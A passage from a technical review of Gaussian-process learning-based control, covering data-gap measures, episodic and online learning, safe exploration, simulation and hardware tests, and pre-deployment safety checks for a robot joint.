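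Lederer and colleagues objected in their 2020 paper that measures such as information gain rate the data for the region as a whole, while the accuracy that control requires varies from state to state. The model has to be good close to the reference, but farther away the feedback can overcome a poor model.

### How close the samples must be

Their alternative starts from the M-fill distance φ(x), the radius of the smallest ball around x that contains M training samples. M is small, so that the measure stays local. The earlier variance bound for M samples within a given distance turns φ(x) into a limit on σ(x). Inserting that limit into √β σ(x) + γ ≤ k_c|r| and solving for the distance gives, when g is known,

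φ²(x) ≤ −l² log(1 − (k_c|r| − γ)²/(βσ_f²)) − l² log(1 + σ_n²/(Mσ_f²))

The first term depends on the control task and grows with the error. The second is a deduction for noise, which shrinks as M grows. For the running example with k_c = 2:

| Error \|r\| at which V must fall | Largest σ allowed | Radius for 1 sample | Radius for 10 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | no limit | no samples needed | no samples needed |
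| 3 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.09 | one is never enough | 0.09 |

At |r| = 5, the feedback exceeds any mismatch the prior allows. At |r| = 0.5, a single sample is too noisy on its own, even if it is taken exactly at x.

Suppose the reference is at the leftmost point of the circle, (−2, 0), and the joint's angle is correct but its speed is 1 instead of 0. Then x = (−2, 1) and r = 1, so the nearest sample must be within 0.17 of x. The nearest sample is at (0, 0.75), which is 2.02 away. The difference between the squared distances, 4.06 − 0.03 = 4.03, measures how badly data are lacking near x. With the same error at the rightmost point, the nearest sample is 0.28 away and the difference is 0.05.

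This second shortage is a false alarm. The exact variance formula, using just the four surrounding samples, gives σ = 0.11, well below the 0.20 allowed. The distance test is only a sufficient condition, so it can show a small shortage even where σ is within the limit. The comparison between the two states is still right.

Lederer and colleagues call the actual distance minus the allowed distance the ρ-gap, and propose adding samples where it is large. Their 2020 definition subtracts the squared allowed distance from the unsquared actual distance, so changing units could change which state has the largest gap. It also omits the noise term, which is the same at every state.

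An engineer with a few hundred samples doesn't need the distance test, even though it takes little computation. With the example's 81 samples, computing σ(x) exactly takes only about 6,561 operations, so comparing η(x) with k_c|r| directly is fast enough and avoids the distance test's false alarms.

### Separating f from g

If g is unknown too, each measurement gives f(x) + g(x)u plus noise. At u = 0 the sample measures f alone. At a large u, the g term dominates, and dividing the measurement by u shrinks both the noise and the contribution of f. The table shows what one sample at x achieves when f and g both have a prior standard deviation of 1 and the noise has 0.1:

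| Input u | Remaining σ for f | Remaining σ for g |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Lederer and colleagues therefore define a separate M-fill distance for each function. The distance for f uses only samples with inputs below some limit, and the distance for g uses only samples with large inputs. A data set can be dense around a state and still leave one of the functions uncertain.

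This is likely when the data come from a single controller, because it applies nearly the same input each time the joint passes a given state. Umlauft and Hirche point out that infinitely many pairs of functions then fit the measurements, and suggest briefly switching the motor off to measure f by itself.

The test uses only the size of the input, not its sign, so it undervalues some data. Two samples at the same state, with u = 10 and u = −10, determine both functions, although the condition for f would rate both samples as nearly worthless. Half their sum gives f with a σ of 0.07, and their difference divided by 20 gives g with a σ of 0.007.

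### A measure for other controllers

*The Impact of Data on the Stability of Learning-Based Control* (Lederer, Capone and colleagues, 2020) extends the method to systems with several unknown functions and to any control law with a suitable Lyapunov function. It splits the bound on V̇ into a nominal part, which is its value if the model is right, and an uncertain part that grows with σ. The nominal part has to be negative, because reducing σ does not help a controller that would fail even if its model were right. The method then divides the nominal decrease among the unknown functions, and each function's share determines how close its samples must be.

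Distance is measured over state and input together, in units of each function's length scales, so a sample at the right state but with a very different input counts as far away. The ρ-gap squares both distances, includes the noise term and sets negative values to zero before summing over the functions. If negative values were kept, surplus data for one function could hide a shortage for another.

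The general test is stricter because Lederer and colleagues simplify the formula by replacing √β σ + γ with 2√β σ, which nearly halves the allowed σ. At the state worked through above, the nearest sample would have to be within 0.03 instead of 0.17.

The paper uses the measure to choose a small subset of existing data for a computer that can't process all of it in time. Starting from an empty set, a greedy algorithm repeatedly adds the sample with the largest remaining gap. If one subset can't cover the whole path, the algorithm chooses a separate one for each section. An engineer planning new measurements can use the same loop, with states the machine could visit as candidates. The paper does not prove that the greedy choice is the best.

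It also warns that adding data in one region can raise the error bound in another, because the prediction may become steeper and γ depends on its steepness. With τ = 10⁻⁸ this hardly matters, and in the running example the steepness adds less than 0.001 to η.

### Learning in episodes

Finding the gaps still leaves the question of how to fill them. The algorithm in the 2023 paper by Lederer and colleagues does this by repeating the path:

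1. Compute an error limit v̄ from the prior alone, with μ = 0 and σ = σ_f everywhere.
2. Start the machine exactly on the reference, run the controller along the path and record samples at a high rate.
3. Set the gains so that the next error limit will be at most a fraction ξ of the present one.
4. Thin out the recording, but keep enough samples that σ stays below 4σ_f v̄/l everywhere on the reference.
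5. Refit the GP, compute the new v̄, and repeat from step 2 until v̄ reaches the target.

Step 4 is always possible because the current certificate keeps the machine, and therefore the new samples, within v̄ of the reference. Once there are enough samples at that distance to average out the noise, σ is about σ_f v̄/l, a quarter of what the algorithm allows.

The rest of the proof is short. With a fine enough grid, η is at most 2√β σ, so the formula for the steady error limit gives

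v̄_new ≤ 2ζ√β σ / (|λ_max| − L_σζ√β) ≤ ξ v̄_old

For the squared exponential kernel, the second inequality holds if |λ_max| is at least (1 + 8/ξ) times the minimum L_σζ√β derived earlier. The limit then shrinks by a constant factor in each episode, so it reaches any positive target after finitely many episodes.

For the running example with eigenvalues −s and −2s and a target of 0.01, ignoring the slow growth of β:

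| ξ | s must be at least | Episodes needed at most | Guaranteed probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 286 | 63 | 37% |
| 0.9 | 300 | 31 | 69% |
| 0.5 | 516 | 5 | 95% |

The last column is 1 − N_E δ, where N_E is the number of episodes and δ = 0.01, because the model error bound has to hold again in each episode. Dividing δ by 63 would raise the 37% to 99% and increase √β only from 9.6 to 10.0. The gains are a bigger problem, because even with the smallest valid ζ instead of the paper's formula, s would still have to be about 90 for ξ = 0.95.

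The high gain also makes the first run safe. At s = 286, the prior alone certifies an error of at most 0.12, before the engineer takes any samples. The printed algorithm sets the gains only after the first run, but v̄ already depends on them in step 1, so the engineer must choose them beforehand.

The first certificate assumes that the prior is right, but there are no data to fit it to, so σ_f and l must come from engineering knowledge. The certificate also assumes that each run starts exactly on the reference, which in the running example means at angle 0 with speed 2. A real joint starts from rest, so the engineer would have to add a lead-in that accelerates it smoothly onto the circle, and certify the lead-in too.

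### Learning while the machine runs

Umlauft and Hirche don't wait for the end of a run. Their controller adds a sample at the moment when

√β σ(x) ≥ k_c|r|

The paper's β is the whole multiplier. This is the same comparison that defines a data gap, but the controller makes it only at the current state. V falls as long as the left side is smaller. A noise-free sample reduces σ(x) to zero, which restores the inequality, so V keeps falling and the error goes to zero with probability 1 − δ.

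When measurements are noisy, one sample reduces σ(x) only to slightly below σ_n. The controller therefore stops adding samples once |r| is below √β σ_n/k_c, which is 0.48 in the running example. Averaging repeated samples could reduce the error further, but the controller doesn't collect them under this rule.

Umlauft and Hirche also derive a minimum time between samples, so the controller never has to take infinitely many in a finite time. Their proof assumes that σ changes only when r does, but on a moving reference σ also changes as the joint moves away from its last sample. At the example's speed of 2 units per second and without noise, one sample lasts about 50 milliseconds at |r| = 0.5 but only 1 millisecond at |r| = 0.01, so the interval has no fixed minimum. With the example's noise, a sample lasts at least about 5 milliseconds because the rule stops at |r| = 0.48.

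The controller may also delete samples, as long as √β σ(x) stays below k_c|r| afterwards. Without noise, storing only the newest sample is enough for the proof. On a repeating path, though, keeping old samples avoids having to take them again on the next lap.

Real-time learning adds every sample as it arrives, so updates must be very fast. *Gaussian Process-Based Real-Time Learning for Safety Critical Applications* (Lederer, Conejo and colleagues, 2021) introduced the growing tree of local GPs described earlier. When a local model is full, the tree splits it at random into smaller ones. Only the models active near the current state are evaluated, which keeps predictions fast too. *Asynchronous Distributed Gaussian Process Regression* instead combines several models that work at different speeds, using their error bounds to weight them.

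Adding every sample lowers σ fastest, but readings taken in quick succession often share noise, which can make the band too narrow. Event-triggered learning takes fewer samples, farther apart, but the controller must request each update early enough. If an update takes 40 milliseconds, the controller has to request it at least 40 milliseconds before the inequality would fail. The look-ahead rule of Dai and colleagues makes this kind of early request.

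An episodic certificate bounds the tracking error of the next run before it starts. Event-triggered learning guarantees that the error will shrink, but only if every sample and update during the run succeeds.

### Visiting states that the certificate does not cover

All these methods eventually send the machine to states with few samples, where the certificate is weakest. In the running example with k_c = 2, the certificate fails on the left half of the circle for lack of data, and the joint has to go there to collect it.

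Umlauft and Hirche observe that, because f and g are bounded, the system can run for a limited time with a poor controller, or none, without its state becoming infinite. This is a weak form of safety, because the system can still hit something. In the running example with the motor off, the speed could change by 3 and the position by 1.5 within a second, which is enough for a collision.

A more careful approach starts from a set of states that is already safe and expands it. In *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025), the controller keeps all the models that fit the data and takes only actions that are safe under all of them. It samples where the uncertainty exceeds a tolerance. Each sample rules out some models, which can enlarge the safe set. The paper proves a limit on the total exploration time. The engineer still has to supply the first safe set, for example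 by finding one Lyapunov function that works for many possible models around a resting position.

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) approximates the set of all models consistent with the data by drawing functions from the GP and enforcing the constraints on each. With enough draws, at least one is probably close to the true dynamics everywhere. The number of draws required by the proof is a conservative worst case, and the paper reports that far fewer were enough in practice. If a controller uses fewer draws than the proof requires, the proof no longer applies and the evidence for its safety is only empirical.

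Jagdt and colleagues use a predictive controller, which plans a few steps ahead and replans after each step. It looks for the trajectory with the largest total σ among those that satisfy the safety constraints. This is the global idea of information again, restricted to safe paths, so the controller may still spend time on states that are irrelevant to the task. *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* requires less prior knowledge. It starts with a linear model that a controller can stabilize, and a GP learns the rest during operation.

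To move the tracking controller's reference to a new point, the engineer must certify every state that the joint might reach around it. With λ = 1, a certified set of size R extends up to √5 R from the reference. If the only samples lie along the path, σ at that distance is about √5 R (for σ_f = l = 1), but the certificate requires it to be at most k_cR/√β. So k_c must exceed √5 × 9.6, or about 21. At k_c = 2, a safe set can't grow along a single path, however many samples the joint takes on it.

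Another option is a backup controller that takes over when exploration becomes risky. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, Goodall and Belardinelli combine a learning agent with such a backup and prove a lower bound on the probability of staying safe. The backup needs its own certificate for every state from which it may have to take over.

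*Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration* (2025) does not use a backup controller. Its controller uses a barrier function, which limits the input so that the state cannot leave a safe set. When model uncertainty prevents the controller from confirming that any input is safe, it explores until it can. It explores only when it needs data to stay safe, whereas most methods explore to enlarge the safe set. Its guarantee depends on learning enough before the state reaches the boundary of the safe set.

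The simplest option for a tracking controller is to use a high gain temporarily. Lederer and colleagues generated the 1,000 training samples for their 2020 simulation with a high-gain controller built on rough prior models. In the running example, the gain k_c = 10 found earlier is enough to certify the whole circle without data.

A high-gain run collects data only near its reference, but a low-gain controller needs data from a wider band. At k_c = 2, with σ = 0.1 throughout the certified set, the set has R = 0.53 and extends almost 1.2 from the reference, so the data must cover circles with radii from about 0.8 to 3.2. The engineer can collect these data by running the joint along several such circles at k_c = 30, where the prior alone guarantees that it stays inside the GP's region, and then lower the gain to 2.

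The drawbacks of high gain described in the previous section apply during these runs, but only while data is being collected. If the motor is too weak or the joint too flexible for k_c = 30, the engineer has to start with slower or smaller movements and a better physical model. Without either, the first run through the left half of the circle is uncertified and needs free space around the arm and an emergency stop.

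## What simulations and robot tests found

Four papers published between 2019 and 2023 compare a computed tracking-error bound with the error of a simulated machine. In each, the error settles below the bound and tends to be largest where the bound is largest, but the bound is many times larger than the error. Tests on physical robots have shown that GP models can improve tracking, which is a weaker result than showing that the error stays within a certified bound.

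Most of the certificate's assumptions hold in a simulation because the programmer generates independent Gaussian noise, gives the controller the exact state and sets no limit on the motor. A simulation can still show whether the bound is small enough to be useful and whether it is larger where the tracking error is larger.

### Samples on half of the path

The first test is the running example, with 81 samples on the right half of the circle and none on the left. Lederer and colleagues found that the certified set is small where there are samples and much larger elsewhere, and that the simulated error rises and falls with the set's size. The plotted sets are too small to be valid because they use the faulty 2019 radius of 0.35η, when the correct position limit is 0.50η.

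The match between the bound and the error is weaker evidence than it looks, because f averages about 2.3 on the left half of the circle and 0.7 on the right. A controller with no model would therefore also have larger errors on the left.

The 2021 test largely removes this problem. Lederer and colleagues replaced sin x₁ with sin 2x₁, which makes the average of f about 1.6 on the left and 1.4 on the right. They placed 25 samples on a grid over 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 3 and −5 ≤ x₂ ≤ 5, with noise variance 0.04, and set k_c = 4 and λ = 2. The simulated error again correlated strongly with the bound. Because the two averages are similar, the lack of data is the more likely cause of the larger errors on the left.

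The correlation supports using σ(x) to find the states where the model is poor. It provides little evidence about the multiplier √β, because a band of ±2σ would widen and narrow in the same places.

The 2021 certificate also needs σ to be fairly small even where there are no samples. The test's √β is about 8.5, so σ has to stay below about 0.64 to meet the limit of 5.5 on η found earlier.

Lederer and colleagues then covered both halves with uniform grids of 4 to 10,000 samples. The bound and the simulated error both fell as the grids became denser. This is better evidence that data reduce the error, because the path and the gains stayed the same.

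### Two-joint arms

Both papers also simulate a two-joint arm with links of unit length, although the introduction to the 2021 paper calls the simulation an experiment with a robotic manipulator.

| | 2019 arm | 2021 arm |
|---|---|---|
| Samples | 81 | 81 |
| Sampled range of each angle and speed | −1 to 1 | −1.5 to 1.5 |
| Share of the region's volume | 1% | 5% |
| k_c and λ | 7 and 1 | 15 and 3 |

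An arm with two joints has four state variables, so 81 samples allow only three values of each. In both tests, the GP region extends from −π to π in every variable, and the references are sinusoidal. Lederer and colleagues convert the certified errors in the joint angles into an area of the plane that the arm will not leave after an initial phase.

To estimate roughly how large the area is, suppose σ is 0.1 for both joints. In the 2019 test, √β is about 13, so η is 1.3 and the valid limit on each joint's position error is 1.3/7 = 0.19 radians. With the arm stretched out, the tip could be off by up to 0.56 link lengths. The same calculation for the 2021 arm, with √β ≈ 12, gives about 0.06 radians per joint and 0.17 link lengths at the tip.

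The 2021 figure is smaller because of the higher gain. The stiffness k_cλ is 45, compared with 7 in 2019, while the samples are farther apart. These two tests therefore show that the method extends to four state variables, but they don't show what the data contribute in that case.

### Data collected along the path

In 2020, Lederer and colleagues tested a controller that also has to learn how strongly its input acts. The system has the running example's f and

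g(x) = 20(1 + ½ sin(x₂/4))

The prior model assumed g = 20 everywhere. A high-gain controller based on the prior models first followed the circle and collected 1,000 samples, with a noise standard deviation of 0.5. The learned controller then followed the same circle for 30 seconds with k_c = 40 and λ = 1.

After a brief settling period, the error stayed below the bound, and the two curves peaked and dipped at almost the same times. The bound was largest where large recorded inputs had left f uncertain. It had a second peak on the left of the circle, where the data contained too few large inputs to determine g well.

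The settling period looks shorter than it is because the plotted error corresponds to |r|. The joint starts at the right angle but at speed 0 instead of 2, so r starts at −2. With a perfect model, |r| falls to 0.02 within about 0.12 seconds. In that time the position error grows to about 0.05. It then decays at rate λ and takes more than two seconds to fall to a tenth of that peak.

The test favoured the method because the data came from the path that the controller later followed, and because Lederer and colleagues chose slowly varying functions so that the GP could extrapolate. They also approximated some of the constants in γ numerically, so the plotted bound falls slightly short of a strict certificate.

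### Denser grids and repeated runs

The 2023 paper on episodic learning tests the time-varying bound v(t), first with 25 samples on the right half of the region. The test uses the function f from 2021, and g is known. The bound rises while the reference crosses the unsampled half, peaks just before the reference returns to the samples, and then falls. The observed error peaks when the bound is large.

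This test also separates two reasons why the bound is too large. Recomputing v(t) with the true model error in place of η, which is possible only in simulation, makes the bound smaller but still leaves it above the tracking error. The paper attributes the remaining gap to linearization around the reference.

The way the formula treats feedback is probably a larger cause. The test's gains give eigenvalues of −10 ± 10i and a stiffness of 200, so a constant mismatch d leaves the joint at rest with an error of d/200 = 0.005d. The formula for v gives 0.14d, 28 times as much, because it divides by the decay rate of 10 instead of the stiffness. Including the allowance for uncertainty that grows with the error would increase the bound by another factor of six when σ_f = l = 1.

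The second simulation covers the whole area around the path with increasingly dense grids. The bound falls almost exactly at the guaranteed rate of 1/√ρ, where ρ is the lowest data density on the path. The observed error falls at a similar rate.

The same simulation also includes the comparison with pure feedback described earlier. For a certified error of 0.1 and σ_f = l = 1, the formulas give a decay rate of about 12 per second with the model and 35 without it. Both rates come from certificates, so they don't show that a real controller without a model would need three times the decay rate to achieve that error. The test sets the bound at 10σ, so σ must be 0.01 along the path, which takes roughly 12,000 grid samples at a noise variance of 0.01.

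The third simulation ran the episodic algorithm with ξ = 0.95, which guarantees that each episode reduces the bound by at least 5%. The bound fell faster during the first ten episodes, because when data are scarce even one extra sample reduces σ by more than the algorithm requires. It then closely followed the guaranteed rate, at which a tenfold reduction takes 45 episodes.

The machine recorded a sample every 0.3 milliseconds, or about 21,000 per lap. The algorithm could discard many of them, and the interval between the samples it kept stayed well above the theoretical minimum. The data requirement therefore looks manageable, but the required gains would be hard to achieve on a real joint. With σ_f = l = 1 and √β = 8.5, the condition for ξ = 0.95 requires a decay rate of about 90 per second and a stiffness of about 34,000.

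### How much larger the bounds are

The papers repeatedly describe their bounds as rather conservative, without saying by how much. The ratio of bound to error can be estimated from the formulas. If the GP's uncertainty is accurate, the model error at a given state is below 0.67σ half the time, whereas the bound allows for √β σ. The table assumes a constant mismatch of 0.67σ and ignores γ:

| Test | √β | Error compared | Valid bound divided by typical error |
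|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, one joint | 9.6 | position | 14 |
| 2019, two-joint arm | 13 | position | 19 |
| 2020, g unknown | 7.2 | filtered error | 11 |
| 2021, one joint | 8.5 | position | 23 |
| 2021, two-joint arm | about 12 | position | 37 |
| 2023, 25 samples | 6.0 | position and velocity together | 250 |

The 2020 figure counts only the uncertainty about f. With the faulty radius, the 2019 ratios would be 10 and 14. The 2023 figure leaves out the allowance for growing uncertainty and would be higher with it. But a mismatch that changes quickly along the path also causes velocity errors. If the mismatch oscillates at 4 radians per second, about as fast as f can vary on this circle, the ratio falls from 250 to about 60.

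The 2023 test has the smallest multiplier but the largest ratio, so tightening the model error bound alone would still leave its certificate loose. Converting the model error into a position error through the stiffness, as described earlier, would help more. In the 2019 test, the position limit is exact for a constant mismatch, and all the excess comes from √β.

These tests cannot confirm the stated probability of 99%, because each setting uses only one or a few data sets. Checking a failure rate of 1% takes about 300 independent data sets. If the bound held for all of them, an engineer could conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. Such a test would probably find no failures if the prior is right, because the bounds are much larger than the actual errors.

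A simulation can be more informative when the prior is wrong. Capone and colleagues simulated an arm that exceeded its error limit with ordinary fitted hyperparameters. That result is better evidence about the certificate's weak point than another run in which the error stays far below the bound.

### A pendulum and a riderless bicycle

In *Gaussian Processes Model-based Control of Underactuated Balance Robots*, Chen, Yi and Song (2020) tested GP models on two physical machines that fall over without control. One is a rotary pendulum, in which a motor turns a horizontal arm to keep a freely swinging pendulum at its end upright. The other is a riderless bicycle that balances by steering and changing speed.

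These machines have fewer motors than directions of motion, so the control law from the first section can't be applied directly. To move the pendulum's arm along a path, the controller has to let the pendulum lean. A planner looks about half a second ahead and chooses the lean, and a faster controller uses a GP to calculate the motor voltage that produces it.

The experimenters collected the pendulum data before the machine could balance. They swung the pendulum up by hand while the motor ran on a fixed pattern of two sine waves, and recorded the motion within 60 degrees of upright. The pendulum often fell in less than a second. The 800 training samples, taken at 100 readings per second, amount to eight seconds of motion.

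A fall would have severely damaged the bicycle, so the experimenters collected its data with an existing controller, in seven rides of seven seconds each along wavy paths.

They compared the GP controller with one based on a physical model. The table gives root-mean-square errors, with the bicycle's position measured along one axis:

| Test | Path error, physical model | Path error, GP | Balance error, physical model | Balance error, GP |
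|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 19.5° | 7.5° | 3.3° | 1.6° |
| Bicycle, straight line | 0.6 m | 0.3 m | 2.3° | 0.9° |
| Bicycle, wavy path | 0.9 m | 0.4 m | 4.1° | 2.0° |
| Bicycle, circle | 0.9 m | 0.7 m | 2.5° | 1.7° |

The GP controller had smaller errors in every test, but the bicycle's tracking was still poor. The wavy path is 0.8 metres from peak to peak, so a bicycle riding straight down the middle would have a root-mean-square error of only 0.28 metres. On the circle, the difference in position error is small compared with the variation between runs and could be due to chance, since there were only five runs.

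The improvement also can't be credited to the GP alone, because the physical-model controller used a different planner to choose the lean. Chen and colleagues report that an earlier GP controller, which used the older planning method, tracked worse than the physical-model controller even though the GP predicted the motion more accurately. So for a machine that has to balance, a more accurate model doesn't guarantee a smaller tracking error if the rest of the controller uses it badly.

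The clearest evidence about the effect of more data comes from pendulum tests that varied the number of samples. With 200 samples, the GP controller barely balanced the pendulum and had large errors. Path and balance errors both fell as the number of samples rose to 800, and with 800 samples the GP controller did better than the physical-model controller. The planner and path stayed the same, so the additional data probably caused the improvement.

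Chen and colleagues also tested whether the GP's uncertainty is useful in planning. The planner adds a penalty for plans on which the GP is uncertain, with a weight ν. Using the model with 200 samples, they found:

| Weight ν | Average GP variance during the run | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.255 | large errors |
| 10 | 0.174 | good compromise between tracking and balance |
| 40 | 0.108 | tracking similar or slightly worse |
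| 60 | 0.108 | tracking similar or slightly worse |
| above 80 | not reported | pendulum fell |

A moderate penalty kept the machine in states where the GP's uncertainty, σ(x), was lower, and this reduced the errors. The result is direct hardware evidence that σ(x) is informative, and that evidence doesn't depend on the size of √β. The machine's falls at high penalty weights show that avoiding uncertainty can conflict with keeping it stable.

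In a companion simulation, the experimenters started the pendulum from 10,000 random states. With a model trained on 400 samples, the final error was below 0.76 for about 82% of the starting states, and the system diverged for the other 18%, which an average over successful runs would leave out.

Chen and colleagues prove that the error shrinks into a bounded set, provided the model error stays within a GP bound at every input. They don't report the set's size for the hardware runs, so the measured errors can't be compared with a certified bound. The proof uses the multiplier of Srinivas and colleagues, which is about 1,700 for 200 samples, δ = 0.01 and an information gain of 10.

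Even the lowest average variance in the table, 0.108, corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.33 volts. Applying the multiplier gives a model error bound of about 560 volts, while the motor is limited to 5 volts. A multiplier of 10, typical of the Bayesian bounds above, would reduce the bound to 3.3 volts, which is still two thirds of what the motor can supply.

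## Checking a learned controller before deployment

Lederer and colleagues (2019) propose checking a controller before it runs by comparing the certified error set with the space available. The original design in the running example fails this check, but an engineer can repair it in several ways.

### The check on the running example

The first number comes from the physical layout. Suppose the joint swings an arm half a metre long, and a post stands 30 centimetres beyond each end of the swing, measured along the arc. The engineer sets aside 5 centimetres for bending of the arm. The remaining 25 centimetres correspond to 0.5 radians, so the position error e₁ must never exceed 0.5. (A single joint always moves on the same arc, so it can only hit a fixed post by overshooting. If people or other machines rely on its timing, the limit matters along the whole swing.)

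Next, the engineer sets the failure probability δ and the prior. With δ = 0.01, σ_f = l = 1 and the original 81 samples, the model error bound is η(x) = 9.6σ(x) + 0.1.

The tolerance determines how large η may be. Since λ = 1, a position-error tolerance of 0.5 corresponds to a certified set of size R = 0.5. The set contains all errors with |r| ≤ 0.5 and |e₁| ≤ 0.5, so the joint's speed may differ from the reference by up to 1. The proof works if η(x) stays below k_cR = 1 at every state the set covers as the reference goes around the circle. This requires σ(x) to stay below about 0.09.

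These states have angles between −2.5 and 2.5 and speeds between −3 and 3. They all lie inside the region where the model error bound holds, so this part of the check passes.

The design fails because the model uncertainty σ is too high outside the sampled rectangle. Inside the rectangle σ is about 0.06, which is low enough, but it rises above 0.09 almost as soon as the angle turns negative. The certificate has to cover the whole path, and the set stays inside the rectangle only while the reference angle is above 0.5, which is 42% of each lap.

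The engineer can now add samples, raise the gain or do some of both. The table gives approximate results:

| Change | k_c | New samples | Largest σ in the set | Certified position error | Motor input to allow for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0 | up to 1 | none | – |
| Dense samples | 2 | 72 | 0.08 | 0.45 | 6.3 |
| Sparse samples and more gain | 4 | 21 | 0.18 | 0.46 | 8.2 |
| More gain only | 20 | 0 | up to 1 | 0.48 | 24 |

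The 72 samples extend the existing grid to the left half at the same spacing, and the 21 samples lie one length scale apart. Doubling the gain therefore saves 51 samples. A gain of 20 requires no samples on the left, but it would destabilize a joint with the 10-hertz resonance described earlier, because that joint is stable only at gains up to 6.3.

The last column is the input the motor must be able to supply for the proof to hold. With dense samples, following the circle takes up to 2.6, feedback inside the certified set can add 1.8, prediction error can add 0.9, and the change in f when the joint is off its path can add 1.0. A motor that supplies only 5 would fail this check, even though the four worst cases are very unlikely to coincide.

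Changing the task is sometimes easier than changing the controller. If the engineer excludes the left half and has the joint follow x_d = 1.5 + sin t, between 0.5 and 2.5 radians, the certified set stays inside the sampled rectangle. The original 81 samples and k_c = 2 are then enough to certify a position error bound of about 0.43. Slowing the original motion to half speed still requires new data on the left, because the joint visits the same angles, but it narrows the range of speeds and so reduces the number of new samples from 72 to 56.

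After any of these changes, the engineer has to repeat the check from the start. Collecting the new samples safely may require a temporarily high feedback gain.

### What the 1% means for a deployed machine

The failure probability δ applies to one draw of the unknown function f and one set of measurements, not to a lap or an hour of operation. A false certificate may go unnoticed for a long time because the joint may never reach a state where the model error bound fails.

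For a manufacturer with 200 joints, the meaning of δ = 1% depends on whether each joint has its own model. If each model is learned from its own joint's data, at most two of the 200 certificates will be false on average. If the manufacturer learns one model from one joint and copies it to the others, there is at most a 1% chance that the certificate is false for the joint that supplied the data, but if it is false, the other 199 joints use the same faulty model. Differences between the joints add a further error that δ doesn't cover.

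Each retraining adds another chance that the error bound fails, as in the episodic method. With weekly retraining, the bound would be guaranteed to hold for a whole year with a probability of only 48%, unless the engineer divides δ by 52.

Safety engineers usually work with failure rates per hour, but converting δ into an hourly rate is misleading. Hardware failures are spread over the years, whereas a wrong model is already wrong when the machine is first switched on, so with δ = 0.01 the relevant figure for the first hour is 1%. Spreading δ over 20 years of continuous operation gives 6·10⁻⁸ per hour, which is below the 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour allowed by performance level d, a common requirement for safety functions on industrial robots.

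Making δ smaller hardly widens the band, as shown earlier. But few engineers could claim to be 99.9999% sure that their prior is right, so beyond some point a smaller δ adds nothing to safety.

### What a reviewer should ask for

A reviewer should first ask for a map of η(x)/(k_cR) over every state in the certified set, because the proof requires this ratio to be below 1 everywhere. The number of samples is a poor substitute for this map, because 10,000 more samples on the right half of the circle would barely change the gap on the left.

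A reviewer can find such gaps quickly, without inverting a matrix, by using the variance bound that Lederer and colleagues derive from nearby samples, but the bound is too loose for approving a design. In the middle of a cell of the extended grid, four samples lie within a distance of 0.42. The bound there is σ ≤ 0.40, but the actual value is about 0.06, so a reviewer who relied on the bound would reject a design that passes.

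The source of the prior matters more than any other entry in the file. The reviewer needs to know who chose the length scale, what knowledge they based it on, and how the result changes if it is wrong. In the running example, the 153 samples are closely spaced only relative to the assumed length scale of 1. If the true length scale is 0.5, the same samples leave σ at nearly 0.4 midway between the rows, and η is then almost four times what the controller tolerates.

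Held-out tests can expose a bad prior if the engineer takes the test samples where the existing data are sparsest. A random selection from those data would mostly test states that they already cover well. For each test sample, the engineer divides the prediction error by √(σ² + σ_n²). If the prior is right, about 5% of these scores exceed 2 and fewer than one in 10,000 exceed 4. A score of 5 among 30 test samples is therefore strong evidence against the prior. Checking only for violations of the 9.6σ band would be a much weaker test, because the band has not failed in this case.

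The file should also include the margins for noise and hardware. In the dense-sample design, the certified position error is 0.45 and the tolerance is 0.50, so an error of 0.05 in the measured r uses up the whole margin. The reviewer should also see the largest input the motor can supply, the lowest resonance frequency and the delay between measurement and response.

Finally, the file should list what triggers a new check, including retraining, a new payload, a different gain, a new reference path and a replaced gearbox. Wear is harder to handle because it happens without a decision that could prompt a check. In the dense-sample design, η is at most 0.9 and the proof holds up to 1.0, so the certificate still holds if f drifts by up to 0.1. To detect drift, the engineer can regularly average 100 differences between the measured and predicted accelerations at the same states and compare the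 average with the one recorded at commissioning. With independent noise of 0.1, each average is accurate to about 0.01, so a drift of 0.1 is easy to detect.

The certificate can also be used as an alarm. If the joint starts inside the certified set and |r| later exceeds 0.5, either the 1% case has occurred or an assumption is false. In both cases the machine should stop until someone finds the cause.

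### Other ways to gain assurance

Several other methods address the same problem:

| Method | What it guarantees | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Certified error set | The tracking error stays below a limit, with probability 1 − δ | Prior, noise model, enough motor power |
| Safety filter with a control barrier function | The state stays in a safe set, with probability 1 − δ | The same, and a safe input always exists |
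| Reachability analysis | The machine stays within a computed set of states for a given time | A bound on the model error |
| Verified neural Lyapunov function | The error shrinks from every start in a region | A known model, or a bound on its error |
| Statistical testing | The failure rate is below a limit, with stated confidence | Future runs resemble the test runs |

**Safety filters.** A safety filter passes the controller's command to the motor unless the command is unsafe, in which case it makes the smallest change that restores safety. To keep the joint's angle below 2.5, the engineer can use the barrier function

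h = α(2.5 − x₁) − x₂

with α > 0. As long as h is not negative, the joint approaches the limit ever more slowly and never crosses it. To keep h from becoming negative, the filter enforces ḣ ≥ −κh for some κ > 0. Inserting the system equation and allowing for the worst model error gives an upper limit on the input:

u ≤ κh − αx₂ − μ(x) − η(x)

The filter uses the same η(x) as the tracking certificate, so it also fails if the prior is wrong. It acts only near the limit, so a large model error elsewhere doesn't matter, but the motor has to be strong enough. At rest at the right-hand limit, where samples are dense, the filter requires a backward push of about 1.6, compared with a push of 9.7 at the left-hand limit, where there are no samples. A motor that supplies 5 cannot provide 9.7, so the filter has no safe command there.

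The barrier-function methods described earlier that learn during operation can lower η near the limit, and with it the push that the filter demands.

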